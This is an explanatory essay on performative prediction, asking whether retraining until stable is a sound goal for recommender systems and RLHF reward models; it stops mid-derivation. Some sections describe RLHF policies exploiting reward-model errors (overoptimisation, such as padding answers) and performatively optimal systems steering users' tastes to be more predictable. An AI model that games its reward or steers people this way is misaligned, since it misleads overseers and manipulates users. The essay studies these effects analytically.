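# Whether performative stability is a suitable target for a value learner

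## What performative stability is, and why it could count as success

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons and then acts on the inference. Recommender systems do this with clicks and viewing times, and developers train chat assistants on people's comparisons of answers. In both cases, the system's output may change people's later choices and ratings, which become the next training data.

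The study of such loops is called performative prediction. A prediction is performative when making it changes the thing it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. A traffic app makes a performative prediction when it names the fastest road and so fills it with cars. A bank does too when its high estimate of a borrower's risk leads to an interest rate that the borrower cannot pay.

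A model in such a loop is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on people's responses returns the same model. For a value learner this looks a lot like success, because people's responses keep confirming the system's estimate of what they want. Whether it is success depends on how the estimate and the responses came to agree.

### One app, retrained every month

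A hypothetical dinner app offers a household a few recipes every evening, each with a "match" score, the predicted chance that the household will like the dish. After the meal, the household gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The score comes from a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would rate an output. The reward model also serves as the training goal for the policy, the model that selects which recipes to offer.

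Chat assistants have the same two parts. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how developers first turn people's rankings of answers into a numerical reward, then adjust the language model to make preferred answers more likely. Annotators usually compare two answers at a time. The standard assumption about their choices, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, r_A and r_B, and equals 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). The app can use thumbs ratings, which are simpler.

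Every month, the company refits the reward model on the latest thumbs ratings and deploys the new version, a practice called repeated retraining. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same practice for language models, where developers can refine the reward model with the updated language model and new human feedback. But this month's ratings depend on last month's app. A household that reads "90% match" above a curry expects to enjoy it, which may affect its rating.

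### Stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the loop its standard mathematical form. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model and z for one piece of data, here a recipe together with the household's verdict on it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a number that is large when the model predicts z badly. Textbook machine learning draws z from a distribution that stays put. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with D(θ), the induced distribution: the data that arise once the model with parameters θ is in use and people have responded to it. The average loss of a model on the data it gives rise to is then

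PR(θ) = E_{z~D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ),

which they call the performative risk. The model appears in it twice, once as the thing that predicts and once as a cause of the data. A stable model is one that comes out best when the data stay as that model has left them:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z~D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ).

Performative optimality lets the data vary as well. Each candidate faces the data that it would itself bring about, and the candidate with the lowest loss wins:

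θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{z~D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

A biased-coin example from the same paper shows how far apart these can be, and it fits the dinner app with some relabelling. A recipe either contains chilli (X = 1) or doesn't (X = −1). The app shows a match score of 1/2 + θX, and the household leans a little toward the score it reads, so the chance of a thumbs up is 1/2 + μX + εθX. μ is the household's own taste for chilli, and ε is the strength of the app's influence. Both are 0.2 in this illustration. An app that showed 50% for every recipe would not influence the household, which would like 70% of the chilli dishes.

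The company fits its first real model to those data and displays 70%. Households now like 74% of the chilli dishes, because the score has influenced them. The next three versions display 74%, 74.8% and 74.96%. The sequence converges to θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, which corresponds to a displayed score of 75%. When the app displays 75%, households like 75% of the chilli dishes.

The performatively optimal model is θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3. It displays 83.3% for dishes that the household will then like only 76.7% of the time. Its squared loss is still lower than the stable model's, 0.1833 against 0.1875, because the exaggeration makes the household more predictable by enough to outweigh the error. Of the two, only the stable model is accurate. A counterfactual anchor, which is a rule that takes as evidence of value the judgment people would have given had the system not influenced them, would return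 70%, which neither model displays.

Economists studied this situation in election forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a published forecast can come true even though it affects the outcome. Their argument assumes only that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Some forecast between 0 and 100% must then match the result that follows from publishing it. A pollster who published that forecast would be right on election day, though the vote might differ from what it would have been with no published forecast.

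### When retraining settles down

In their central theorem, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable model if the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex and the data respond to the model with a sensitivity ε below γ/β. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

Sensitivity limits how much the data can change when the model changes. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between the two distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into the other. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, summarize this as "similar models lead to similar distributions" and point out that ε grows with both the strength of the effect on each person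 and the share of people a model change affects.

Smoothness concerns the slope of the loss, which the training procedure uses to decide which way to adjust the parameters. If the loss is β-smooth, a small change in the data or the parameters changes the slope by at most β times the size of that change. Strong convexity means that the loss, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl whose sides curve upward at a rate of at least γ everywhere. The bowl has one lowest point, and a slight tilt moves that point only a little.

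If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the loss changes by at most εβ, and the minimum of the loss, which is the next model, shifts by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below one, any two starting models get closer together after each round, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem they all converge to a single point. In the dinner app the ratio is 0.2, so the gap to 75% fell from five points to one and then to a fifth of a point.

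Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the influence on the data. Retraining can also cycle when the response has jumps. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. Such jumps are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff receive extra help, and the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. If the influence is too strong, retraining can diverge even though a stable point exists. When the outcome is 1 + εθ with ε above one, the point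 1/(1 − ε) is stable, but retraining diverges to infinity from any other starting point.

It is hard to know how often deployed value learners meet these conditions. A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped in its parameters, though Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity with respect to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The size of ε depends on how the data change with the deployed model, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded this relationship in real deployments. Experiments use synthetic data or add a made-up response to a real dataset.

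Recent results require much weaker assumptions. Farina and Perdomo let the learner pick a model at random from a set at each use, and call the mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture induces. They prove that any "no-regret" procedure (one whose average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight) produces a stable mixture, however people respond. By contrast, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable once εβ/γ exceeds one. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) is about reaching such mixtures with few deployments, which matters to a company that cannot release thousands of versions to its users.

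### What people judge, and how they judge it

D(θ) combines all the effects of deployment on the data. For a value learner, these can be of at least two kinds, which deserve separate names.

Retraining a dinner app can change the ratings it collects in two ways. First, it can change which dishes the household rates. After a few months of retraining, the app offers mostly chilli dishes, so most of the thumbs concern chilli dishes, although the household would give any particular dish the same thumb as before. Second, it can change the household's tastes. The household liked a certain lentil soup in spring but gives the same soup a thumbs down in autumn, because months of chilli have made it taste bland. A company that only counts thumbs could easily confuse the two changes, since mild dishes collect fewer thumbs up whether the app hardly ever serves them or the household has stopped liking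 them.

A calculation in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows why it matters whether deployment changes what is judged or changes the judge. Suppose a reward model is flexible enough to fit each item separately. Under squared loss, its best prediction for an item is the average verdict on that item. Deployment can make the item ten times rarer or ten times more common without changing this prediction, as long as the item still appears. On these assumptions, deployment affects the reward model's estimates only by changing how the judge responds, and any change in the average verdict on an item changes its estimate by the same amount.

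These assumptions are generous, because a model of limited capacity will trade accuracy on rare dishes for accuracy on common ones, and a dish that vanishes from the menu generates no verdicts to fit. A change in what is judged can therefore do harm too, but of a familiar statistical kind, and a company that noticed it could put the missing dishes back on the menu and ask for new verdicts on them. If the judge has changed, asking again would only collect the changed judge's verdicts.

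Kehrenberg and colleagues make a related distinction in the technical literature, using "outcome performativity" for cases in which deployment changes the outcomes but not the features of people and items. The term covers a household whose taste has shifted, but also a pupil who graduates because the school sent a tutor, and we would not say that the tutor changed the pupil's values. We cannot tell from D(θ) whether a higher rating reflects a new taste, a better experience or deference to the number on the screen. The later cases, from recommender systems to chat assistants, depend on which change has taken place. Experiments that retrain a language model against an unchanging judge can show only a change in what is judged.

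### The case for stability

The plainest argument for stability as a goal is that a stable model fits the people it now serves. Perdomo and colleagues stress that its predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, whereas an ordinary model's predictions match only the past. This may seem exactly right to someone who thinks that tastes change all the time and that a system should serve people as they are now, not as they were three years ago. In the example, the household does like 75% of the chilli dishes, so it would be hard to justify telling it that its real figure is 70%.

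Retraining also stops changing the model once it is stable. Farina and Perdomo give this as the motivation for the concept. Without stability, a developer keeps updating the model because it no longer fits the current data, but each update shifts the data again, and this feedback may escalate. At a stable point, the developer has no reason to deviate. Users also benefit because next month's system will treat them as this month's did.

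Performative stability is also easier to check than optimality. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the test, a developer only has to collect data under the deployed model, fit the best model to them, and see whether it beats the deployed one. To certify optimality, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would have induced, and those data do not exist. A counterfactual anchor is even harder to check, because it depends on the judgments of people whom the system never influenced. The test for stability does assume that people have finished responding to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that when people adapt slowly, the data depend on their own history as well as on the model. Stability then requires both that the distribution has stopped changing under the model and that the model is the best fit to that distribution.

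The argument that weighs most for AI safety concerns incentives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take a currently deployed model φ and a candidate θ, write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the candidate's loss on the current data, and split the performative risk in two:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A developer can lower the part before the bracket by fitting people better as they are, which is called learning. The bracket shrinks when the new model pushes people toward behaviour that is easier to predict, which is called steering. Repeated retraining minimises only the learning part, because each step fits the model to people as they currently are, with no plan to change them. A developer who aims at performative optimality is also rewarded for steering, as with the app that displays 83.3%. The same problem arises beyond squared loss. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions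 with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule (a rule that rewards honesty when predictions have no influence), there are situations in which the best-scoring report does not come true.

This is a real advantage, with two limits. First, a procedure can have effects without planning them. The household went from 70% to 75% even though no step of the procedure aimed at that change. Second, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which studies training methods that ignore a prediction's own influence, warns that such predictors may still optimise outcomes while finding a fixed point, with possibly bad consequences.

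Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every performatively optimal one. This keeps stable models close to optimal ones when ε, the model's influence on the data, is small. When ε is large, the bound rules out very little, and a stable model can even have the highest loss of any available model.

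Hardt's defence is the most ambitious because it allows the model to influence people strongly. He assumes that people's response to an item is the sum a·f*(x) + b·f(x), where f* is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a video, and f is the model's own prediction feeding back. If training includes a penalty d on large predictions, each round of retraining turns f into (a·f* + b·f)/(1 + d). When b is positive and d exceeds b − 1, the predictions converge to a fixed multiple of f*. Their absolute values are off, but they rank items as the signal alone would, even if the feedback is far stronger than the signal. If f* is what people value, then on this account retraining produces a model that ranks items by what people value.

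Much depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt works out the case in which it isn't. Without the penalty, the stable prediction for an item is its signal divided by one minus its own feedback strength. Say a stew earns a rating of 4 on its merits, and the app's score has no effect on how people rate it. A curry earns 3 on its merits, plus half of whatever score the app displays. The stable prediction for the stew is 4. For the curry it is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, and people will rate it 6 when the app displays that score. The app and the ratings now both put the curry first, even though the stew is better on its merits. Uneven influence is plausible, since people presumably defer more to a recommendation where they have no firm opinion of their own.

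Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points because the data at such a point do not contradict the model. The guarantee for mixtures adds to this concern because it covers every possible response by people, including one in which households come to like whatever the app shows them. Reaching a stable mixture therefore cannot be evidence that people responded more independently.

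*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) formally describes a case similar to that household. A generative model retrains on its own output under the influence of people's preferences, and those preferences stop changing when they match the average features of what the model produces. The loop is in equilibrium if the model produces a single item and people's preferences match that item, whichever item it is. The loop does not return to some of these equilibria after a small disturbance, so a real system need not end up in one. But a developer who found the loop in such an equilibrium would see complete agreement between the model and the public, and would see the same agreement with any other item. Does agreement between a model and the people it has shaped show that the model has learned what they value?

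## A model whose only stable point has the highest loss

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) argues that developers should minimise performative risk directly rather than aim for stability. It supports this partly with a short example in which repeated retraining converges, as the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees, but to the available model with the highest loss. For a value learner, the example is weaker evidence against counting a stable point as a success than it first appears, because of where the other models' lower loss comes from.

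### The example in numbers

The model has a single parameter θ, and the data consist of a single number z. Once the model is in use, z = εθ, so people move toward the model by a fraction ε of its own position. The loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

The first term rewards the model for having the same sign as z, and the reward grows with the size of both. The second term makes large values of θ costly. Substituting z = εθ gives the performative risk:

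PR(θ) = (γ/2 − βε)θ².

Retraining holds z fixed and picks the best θ for it, which is βz/γ. Each round therefore multiplies θ by εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below one and θ shrinks to 0, the only stable point. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² in the performative risk is negative, so the risk is highest at θ = 0. For any ε between these two thresholds, retraining always converges to the point with the highest performative risk.

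If γ = β = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ ranges from −1 to 1, a company that starts at θ = 1 sees the following.

| Round | Deployed θ | Resulting z | Loss of the deployed model | Loss of its replacement on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.281 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.563 | −0.141 | −0.158 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.422 | −0.079 | −0.089 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each new model beats the current one on the existing data, but once people respond to it, it does worse than its predecessor did. The company began with an optimal model and replaced it in the first round because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, an optimal model need not be the best one for the data it induces.

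Without limits on θ, the loss would fall without bound as θ grew, and no optimal model would exist. With them, the gap in loss between the stable model and the best one is 0.25. It would be 25 if θ ranged from −10 to 10, and Miller and colleagues use wider ranges to show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Their proof also gives 0 as the only stable point for every ε other than γ/β, but on a limited range this holds only for ε below γ/β, which includes 0.75. At ε = 1.5, for instance, θ = 1 is also stable, because the θ that minimizes loss on the resulting data lies beyond the end of the range.

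With ε = 0.4, the same retraining would lead to the same point, and that point would have the lowest risk instead of the highest. Miller and colleagues prove that γ/(2β) is the dividing line more generally. Below it, the performative risk is a bowl whenever the loss meets the conditions of the convergence theorem and people respond to a blend of two models in a sufficiently regular way. (Any given model must do at least as well on the data that the blend induces as on a pool of the data from the two separate deployments.)

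### When the two kinds of model are close

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. The two are therefore close together when people respond weakly (when ε is small). If the two models are a distance d apart, the optimal model's loss on the stable model's data is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2, because the stable model minimizes the loss on that data and the loss has curvature of at least γ. The optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own, so the change in data must lower the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2. But the two sets of data differ by at most εd, which can change the loss by at most Lεd. So γd²/2 is at most Lεd, which means d is at most 2Lε/γ.

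In the dinner app, with ε = 0.2, L = 1 and γ = 2, the bound allows the displayed scores of the stable and the optimal model to differ by 20 percentage points, and they actually differed by 8.3. If the app had a tenth as much influence, the bound would be two points, small enough for a company to ignore whether its model was stable or optimal. In Miller and colleagues' example the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because every model in the range is within 1 of the stable one. They note that the bound becomes vacuous there as soon as ε exceeds γ/(2β), the same value at which the stable model becomes the worst.

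Better training does not close the gap. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* derives a similar bound for a method that guards against errors in the estimated data, and it treats the gap as a property of the problem that no choice of algorithm can remove.

To get this kind of reassurance, a firm would have to know how strongly it influences people. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measure this by a firm's performative power P, the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with any model available to it. They prove that a model fitted to past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, so a firm with little power gains little by anticipating its own effects. They also suggest estimating P for a recommender system from how viewing changes when the first two recommendations swap places.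 This estimate is only a lower bound, because some other change might affect viewers more. A firm would need an upper bound to show that its power is small.

### Where the lower loss comes from

Suppose that z is a household's taste for chilli, with 0 for indifference and negative numbers for dislike, and that θ is the dinner app's estimate of that taste. With β = γ = 1, the loss in the example is equal to

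½(θ − z)² − ½z².

The first part is ordinary prediction error. The second part depends only on the household's taste, and it falls as that taste becomes more extreme in either direction. At θ = 1 the household's taste is 0.75, so the app is wrong by 0.25, which adds 0.031 to the loss. The second part subtracts 0.281. At the stable point, both parts are zero.

So the stable app is more accurate than the optimal app, which has a lower loss only because it has moved the household further. The loss is the same in both directions (θ = −1 and θ = 1), although one app produces a household that loves chilli and the other a household that avoids it.

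Retraining cannot respond to the second part of the loss, because z is fixed while the company fits the next model. Adding a term that depends only on the data to any loss leaves the stable points where they are, but it can turn a stable point from the best model into the worst. If we drop −½z² from the example, the performative risk becomes 0.031θ² and θ = 0 becomes the optimal model, even though the app, the household and the course of retraining do not change.

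The high loss alone is therefore not an objection to stability for a value learner. The household had no leaning toward chilli and the stable app did not change that, which many people would call the best outcome in the example.

The stable app leaves the household's taste unchanged only because that taste starts at zero. If the household starts with a slight taste for chilli, so that z = 0.1 + 0.75θ, retraining settles at θ = 0.4 and the household's taste rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The stable app is then no longer quite the worst, with a loss of −0.08 against −0.35 for the optimal app. The optimal app moves the household's taste further, to 0.85, so aiming for stability reduces the steering here but doesn't prevent it.

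### How minimising performative risk changes people

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked out what happens to the population when a forecaster minimises performative risk. They study yes-or-no outcomes under squared loss, and compare the optimal forecaster with a naive one that predicts whatever it observed last. For a displayed probability q and an actual rate r, the average squared loss is

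(q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows r. Pushing r toward 0 or 1 shrinks the second term, which is why exaggerating lowered the forecaster's loss in the biased-coin example.

In their model, people's behaviour is a weighted average of the forecast and what they would have done anyway. Suppose the household would like 70% of chilli dishes without a forecast, and the forecast has a weight of one quarter. The naive app displays 70%, and the household likes 70% of the dishes. The optimal app displays 80%, and the household likes 72.5%. This lowers the loss only from 0.21 to 0.205. If the weight rises to one half, the optimal app displays 100%, and the household likes 85%. For a household that would have liked slightly less than half of the dishes, the same app would display 0%.

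Tsoy and colleagues find that the exaggeration persists in the long run if the forecaster keeps minimising its discounted future loss. They also consider a forecaster that updates faster than people can react. Its best forecast is the honest one if it minimises only the next period's loss, but its first forecast is biased if it also counts the loss in the period after that, because the bias makes people easier to predict later.

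These results reverse when people react against the forecast, as drivers do when an app tells them which road is emptier. Suppose the household resists the app with the same strength of one quarter. Retraining then settles at 62%, while the optimal app displays 60% and the household likes 62.5%. The optimal app therefore leaves the household slightly closer to its original 70% than the stable one does. So the objection that optimality rewards steering people away from their original tastes depends on people following the system's lead. That seems more likely than resistance when the system makes recommendations, but it isn't guaranteed.

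Not every shift is bad. One of Tsoy and colleagues' examples is a company that forecasts how well its drug works. An exaggerated forecast strengthens the placebo effect, so more patients recover, but it also makes the best drug on the market harder to identify. Minimising performative risk produces both effects, which change the loss only by changing how predictable outcomes are. All these results come from formulas and simulations with a simple linear response, so they show what the objective rewards but not how large the effect would be on real people.

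In Tsoy and colleagues' model, when people follow the forecast, the stable app displays 70%, the same figure a counterfactual anchor would return. In the biased-coin version of the dinner app, the household also liked 70% of the chilli dishes when left alone, yet the stable app displayed 75%. The two versions differ in which forecast has no effect. In the coin version it is 50%, so displaying 70% raises the share of dishes the household likes, whereas in Tsoy and colleagues' model it is the household's own rate. A company that displays 75% and observes 75% cannot tell from those ratings whether the household would have liked 70% or 75% of the dishes without the app.

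Market structure also affects how much a company can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which many firms have the same loss and users choose among them at random. As the number of firms grows, each one's influence shrinks, and the market approaches a stable point even though every firm is trying to minimise its performative risk. If the firms collude, they choose a performatively optimal model, as a monopolist would. On this account, a company that serves nearly everyone has the most to gain from steering.

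Such a company would not need a theory of its users. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* describes a method that deploys slightly different models, measures how the population reacts to each, and uses the differences to lower the performative risk. The method provably reaches points where the risk is nearly flat, which is weaker than reaching the optimum. (The stable point in Miller and colleagues' example is such a point too, at the top of the bowl.)

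### Calibrated predictions that explain nothing

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate predictions can have little value when they influence outcomes. This weakens a defense of stability that concedes loss is the wrong measure and relies on accuracy instead.

A forecast is calibrated if the household likes 70% of the dishes that the app scores at 70%. Multicalibration requires this to hold within many groups as well, such as soups or weekday dinners. Perdomo proves that efficient methods can always find multicalibrated predictions, however abruptly outcomes respond to them, if the outcomes are bounded and the predictions don't change the cases' features. He also proves that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a predictor that passes a suitable set of these calibration tests is performatively stable.

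He then constructs a case in which such a predictor is nearly useless. In the dinner app version, the household faces a cuisine it has never tried and relies almost entirely on the score. The household's probability of liking the dish is one percentage point above the score if the app displays 50% or less, and one point below if it displays more than 50%. No single score is exactly right, but the app can pick at random between 50% and a score slightly above it so that the two errors cancel. As the two scores move closer together, the error measured by any test that varies continuously with the score shrinks to zero.

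By these tests the app is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions explain none of the variance in the household's verdicts. Each verdict is as random as a coin toss, and the average squared loss is about 0.25, roughly the highest that any score could produce. If the app had displayed 0%, the household would have liked 1% of the dishes, and the loss would have been 0.01. The loss would have been the same if the app had displayed 100%, because the household would then have liked 99%.

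Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts are not enough and that a good predictor has to steer outcomes. That follows if the goal is to predict, but his example supports a different conclusion if the goal is to learn what the household values. One of the two best predictors would turn the household against the cuisine and the other would make it an enthusiast, and the loss gives no reason to prefer either. A score of 50% may be the most honest one to give people who have no opinion yet. The calibration tests also cannot detect the app's influence, which should worry a developer. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only the resulting data might think the predictor was not influencing the household at all, even though the score almost entirely determines the household's verdicts.

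### A perfect fit to a changed taste

Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions on how people respond would make stable models optimal as well. An answer would be useful for prediction, because general methods for reaching stability now exist. But it would not settle whether a value learner should aim for stability, as a small change to Miller and colleagues' example shows.

With plain squared error as the loss, retraining on the household with the slight taste for chilli, z = 0.1 + 0.75θ, again takes both the app and the household to 0.4. This time the app's loss is zero, the lowest possible, so the app is performatively optimal as well as stable. The household's taste is still four times as strong as it was. Both criteria measure how well a model fits the data it induces, and here the fit is perfect whether the household is glad of its new taste or would rather not have acquired it.

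Perdomo notes that a loss can reward particular outcomes as well as accuracy, so a developer could add a penalty for moving the household away from 0.1. Retraining would still converge to 0.4, because the penalty depends only on the household and so doesn't change the stable point. A developer who minimised performative risk would respond to the penalty, which is an advantage of optimality over stability. But that developer would first need to know that the household started at 0.1 and have grounds for thinking it should stay there, and the ratings collected at the stable point show only 0.4.

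## Retraining a reward model when the judge stays the same

The app in the last example predicted the household's taste perfectly, but it had also changed that taste. Researchers who retrain language models usually rule this out by replacing the human judge with a fixed program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If the retraining then settles, it can't be because the judge's values moved toward the model, though it may still settle on a bad policy.

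### How iterated RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training chat assistants on people's comparisons of answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides one round of RLHF into three steps, usually starting from a language model fine-tuned on example answers.

1. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a judge picks the better one.
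2. Developers train a reward model to predict the judge's choices, usually under the Bradley-Terry assumption.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers earn more reward.

The reward in step 3 for an answer y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

R is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The logarithm penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to the smoothness constant in the convergence theorem.) The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved.

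In iterated RLHF, the developers then repeat all three steps with the new policy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that they do this because the first reward model, trained on the initial model's mostly poor answers, gives unreliable scores once the policy improves. But every round needs new human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect.

### Why the policy exploits errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the reward model's score as the sum of the judge's true score U and an error e:

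R(x, y) = U(x, y) + e(x, y).

Training makes answers with a high R more likely, whether U or e made R high. If the policy writes eight answers that the judge would rate equally, training favours the one that the reward model overrates most. This follows from picking the highest of several noisy scores, and doesn't require the policy to plan to deceive anyone.

The errors tend to be largest for unfamiliar answers. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward model can be accurate on the comparisons it learned from and still be exploitable once the policy moves beyond them. For example, policies commonly learn to write longer answers because the reward model scores them higher. When the reward model's score keeps rising while the judge's score stalls or falls, researchers call the problem overoptimisation.

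Retraining ought to help, since the judge now sees the answers that the reward model overrated and marks them down. But Gauthier and colleagues argue that by the time the reward model has corrected one error, the policy may already have moved to answers where the reward model makes new errors. An experiment is needed to find out whether the reward model catches up.

### Four rounds against a fixed judge

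Wolf and colleagues ran such an experiment. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the judge in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, on the judge's comparisons. In each of four rounds, the judge compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the team then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

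Iteration helped a great deal. After one round, the judge's score fell sharply below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from the starting model. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, the score stayed positive even at that distance. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's also narrowed with each round.

Training each new reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds produced the largest gain. This gave higher scores than using only the latest data or a constant-size sample from all rounds, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the reward models from different rounds took less compute but did no better than using the latest one. With the larger reward models, however, combining several of them gave scores close to those from pooling.

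The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the safest choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it could not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average score from the judge did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round.

For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every design. Average scores partly hide this overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores and found that the reward model's scores diverged from the judge's again in every round once the policy had moved far enough.

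Pooling differs somewhat from the repeated retraining in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, where each new model fits only the data from the latest deployment. The best results therefore came from a loop that kept answers its current policy might no longer give. Four rounds are too few to show where any of these loops would end up.

### What a stable reward model would guarantee

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as a case of performative prediction. The predictive model is the reward model, with parameters φ, and the distribution it induces, D(φ), consists of the answers a policy gives after training against it. A reward model is stable if it is still the best fit to the judge's verdicts on those answers, so that refitting leaves it unchanged. They write that such a reward model "would not be over-optimised".

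Repeatedly retraining the reward model may not reach a stable point. The convergence theorem requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Here the data come from a policy optimised to get high scores from that model, so a slight change in the scores can produce a very different policy, and therefore very different data.

When the penalty coefficient β is small, a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy. For the policy that maximises the penalised reward, the odds of giving answer A over answer B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((R_A − R_B)/β). Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so if retraining raises A's score by 0.001 relative to B's, those odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A real training run stops well short of this optimum, so the actual jump is smaller, but a larger β would still make the retraining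 loop steadier.

The theorem also requires the loss to curve upward in every direction. But Gauthier and colleagues measured a small neural reward model's loss at 81 points during training and found that it curved downward in at least one direction at every point.

With an unchanging judge, a loop can even fail to settle at all. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their loop has three settings:

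- λ is the share of the compared answers that comes from the current policy and not from a fixed source.
- α is the degree to which the reference model, which holds the policy back, follows the current policy.
- b is the strength of each update.

Suppose the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability ½ + a. Cycles like this can arise when different annotators care about different qualities. An even mix of the three answers is then a fixed point, but the policy circles around it without ever reaching it if

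α² + a²b²λ²/3 > 1.

With 80% preferences (a = 0.3), α = 0.5, and all comparisons drawn from the current policy, this happens whenever b exceeds 5. If the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking instead, the policy tends to concentrate on the top answer, and when α = 1 it ends up giving only that answer. Chen and colleagues saw both patterns when they simulated the loop on preference tables they had built from human ratings.

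They also prove that the loop always settles if α and the product bλ are small enough. A developer can therefore make a loop stable by changing its settings. In the extreme case, with α and λ both at zero, the policy has no effect on the next round, so the loop settles immediately. Settling is then very weak evidence about how well the policy serves the judge, though this may still be a sensible way to run the loop.

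### A loop that settles on a poor answer

Gauthier and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of iterated RLHF, that the policy at a stable point can be much worse than the best one available, even though the judge never changes.

In their model an answer is a point y in space, and the judge's score peaks at a target y*:

U(y) = U_max exp(−τ‖y − y*‖²).

The constant τ sets how quickly the score falls with distance from the target. The reward model is linear, so it predicts a score of w·y, where w is a list of weights. The policy picks the answer that maximises

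w·y − (β/2)‖y‖²,

in which the second term plays the part of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives y = w/β. The judge scores this answer, and the reward model takes a small step of size η to reduce its squared error. Without weight decay (an optional shrinking of the weights), the step is

w_new = w + η(U(y) − w·y)y.

Because y is just w divided by β, this is the same as

w_new = [1 + (η/β)(U(y) − w·y)]w.

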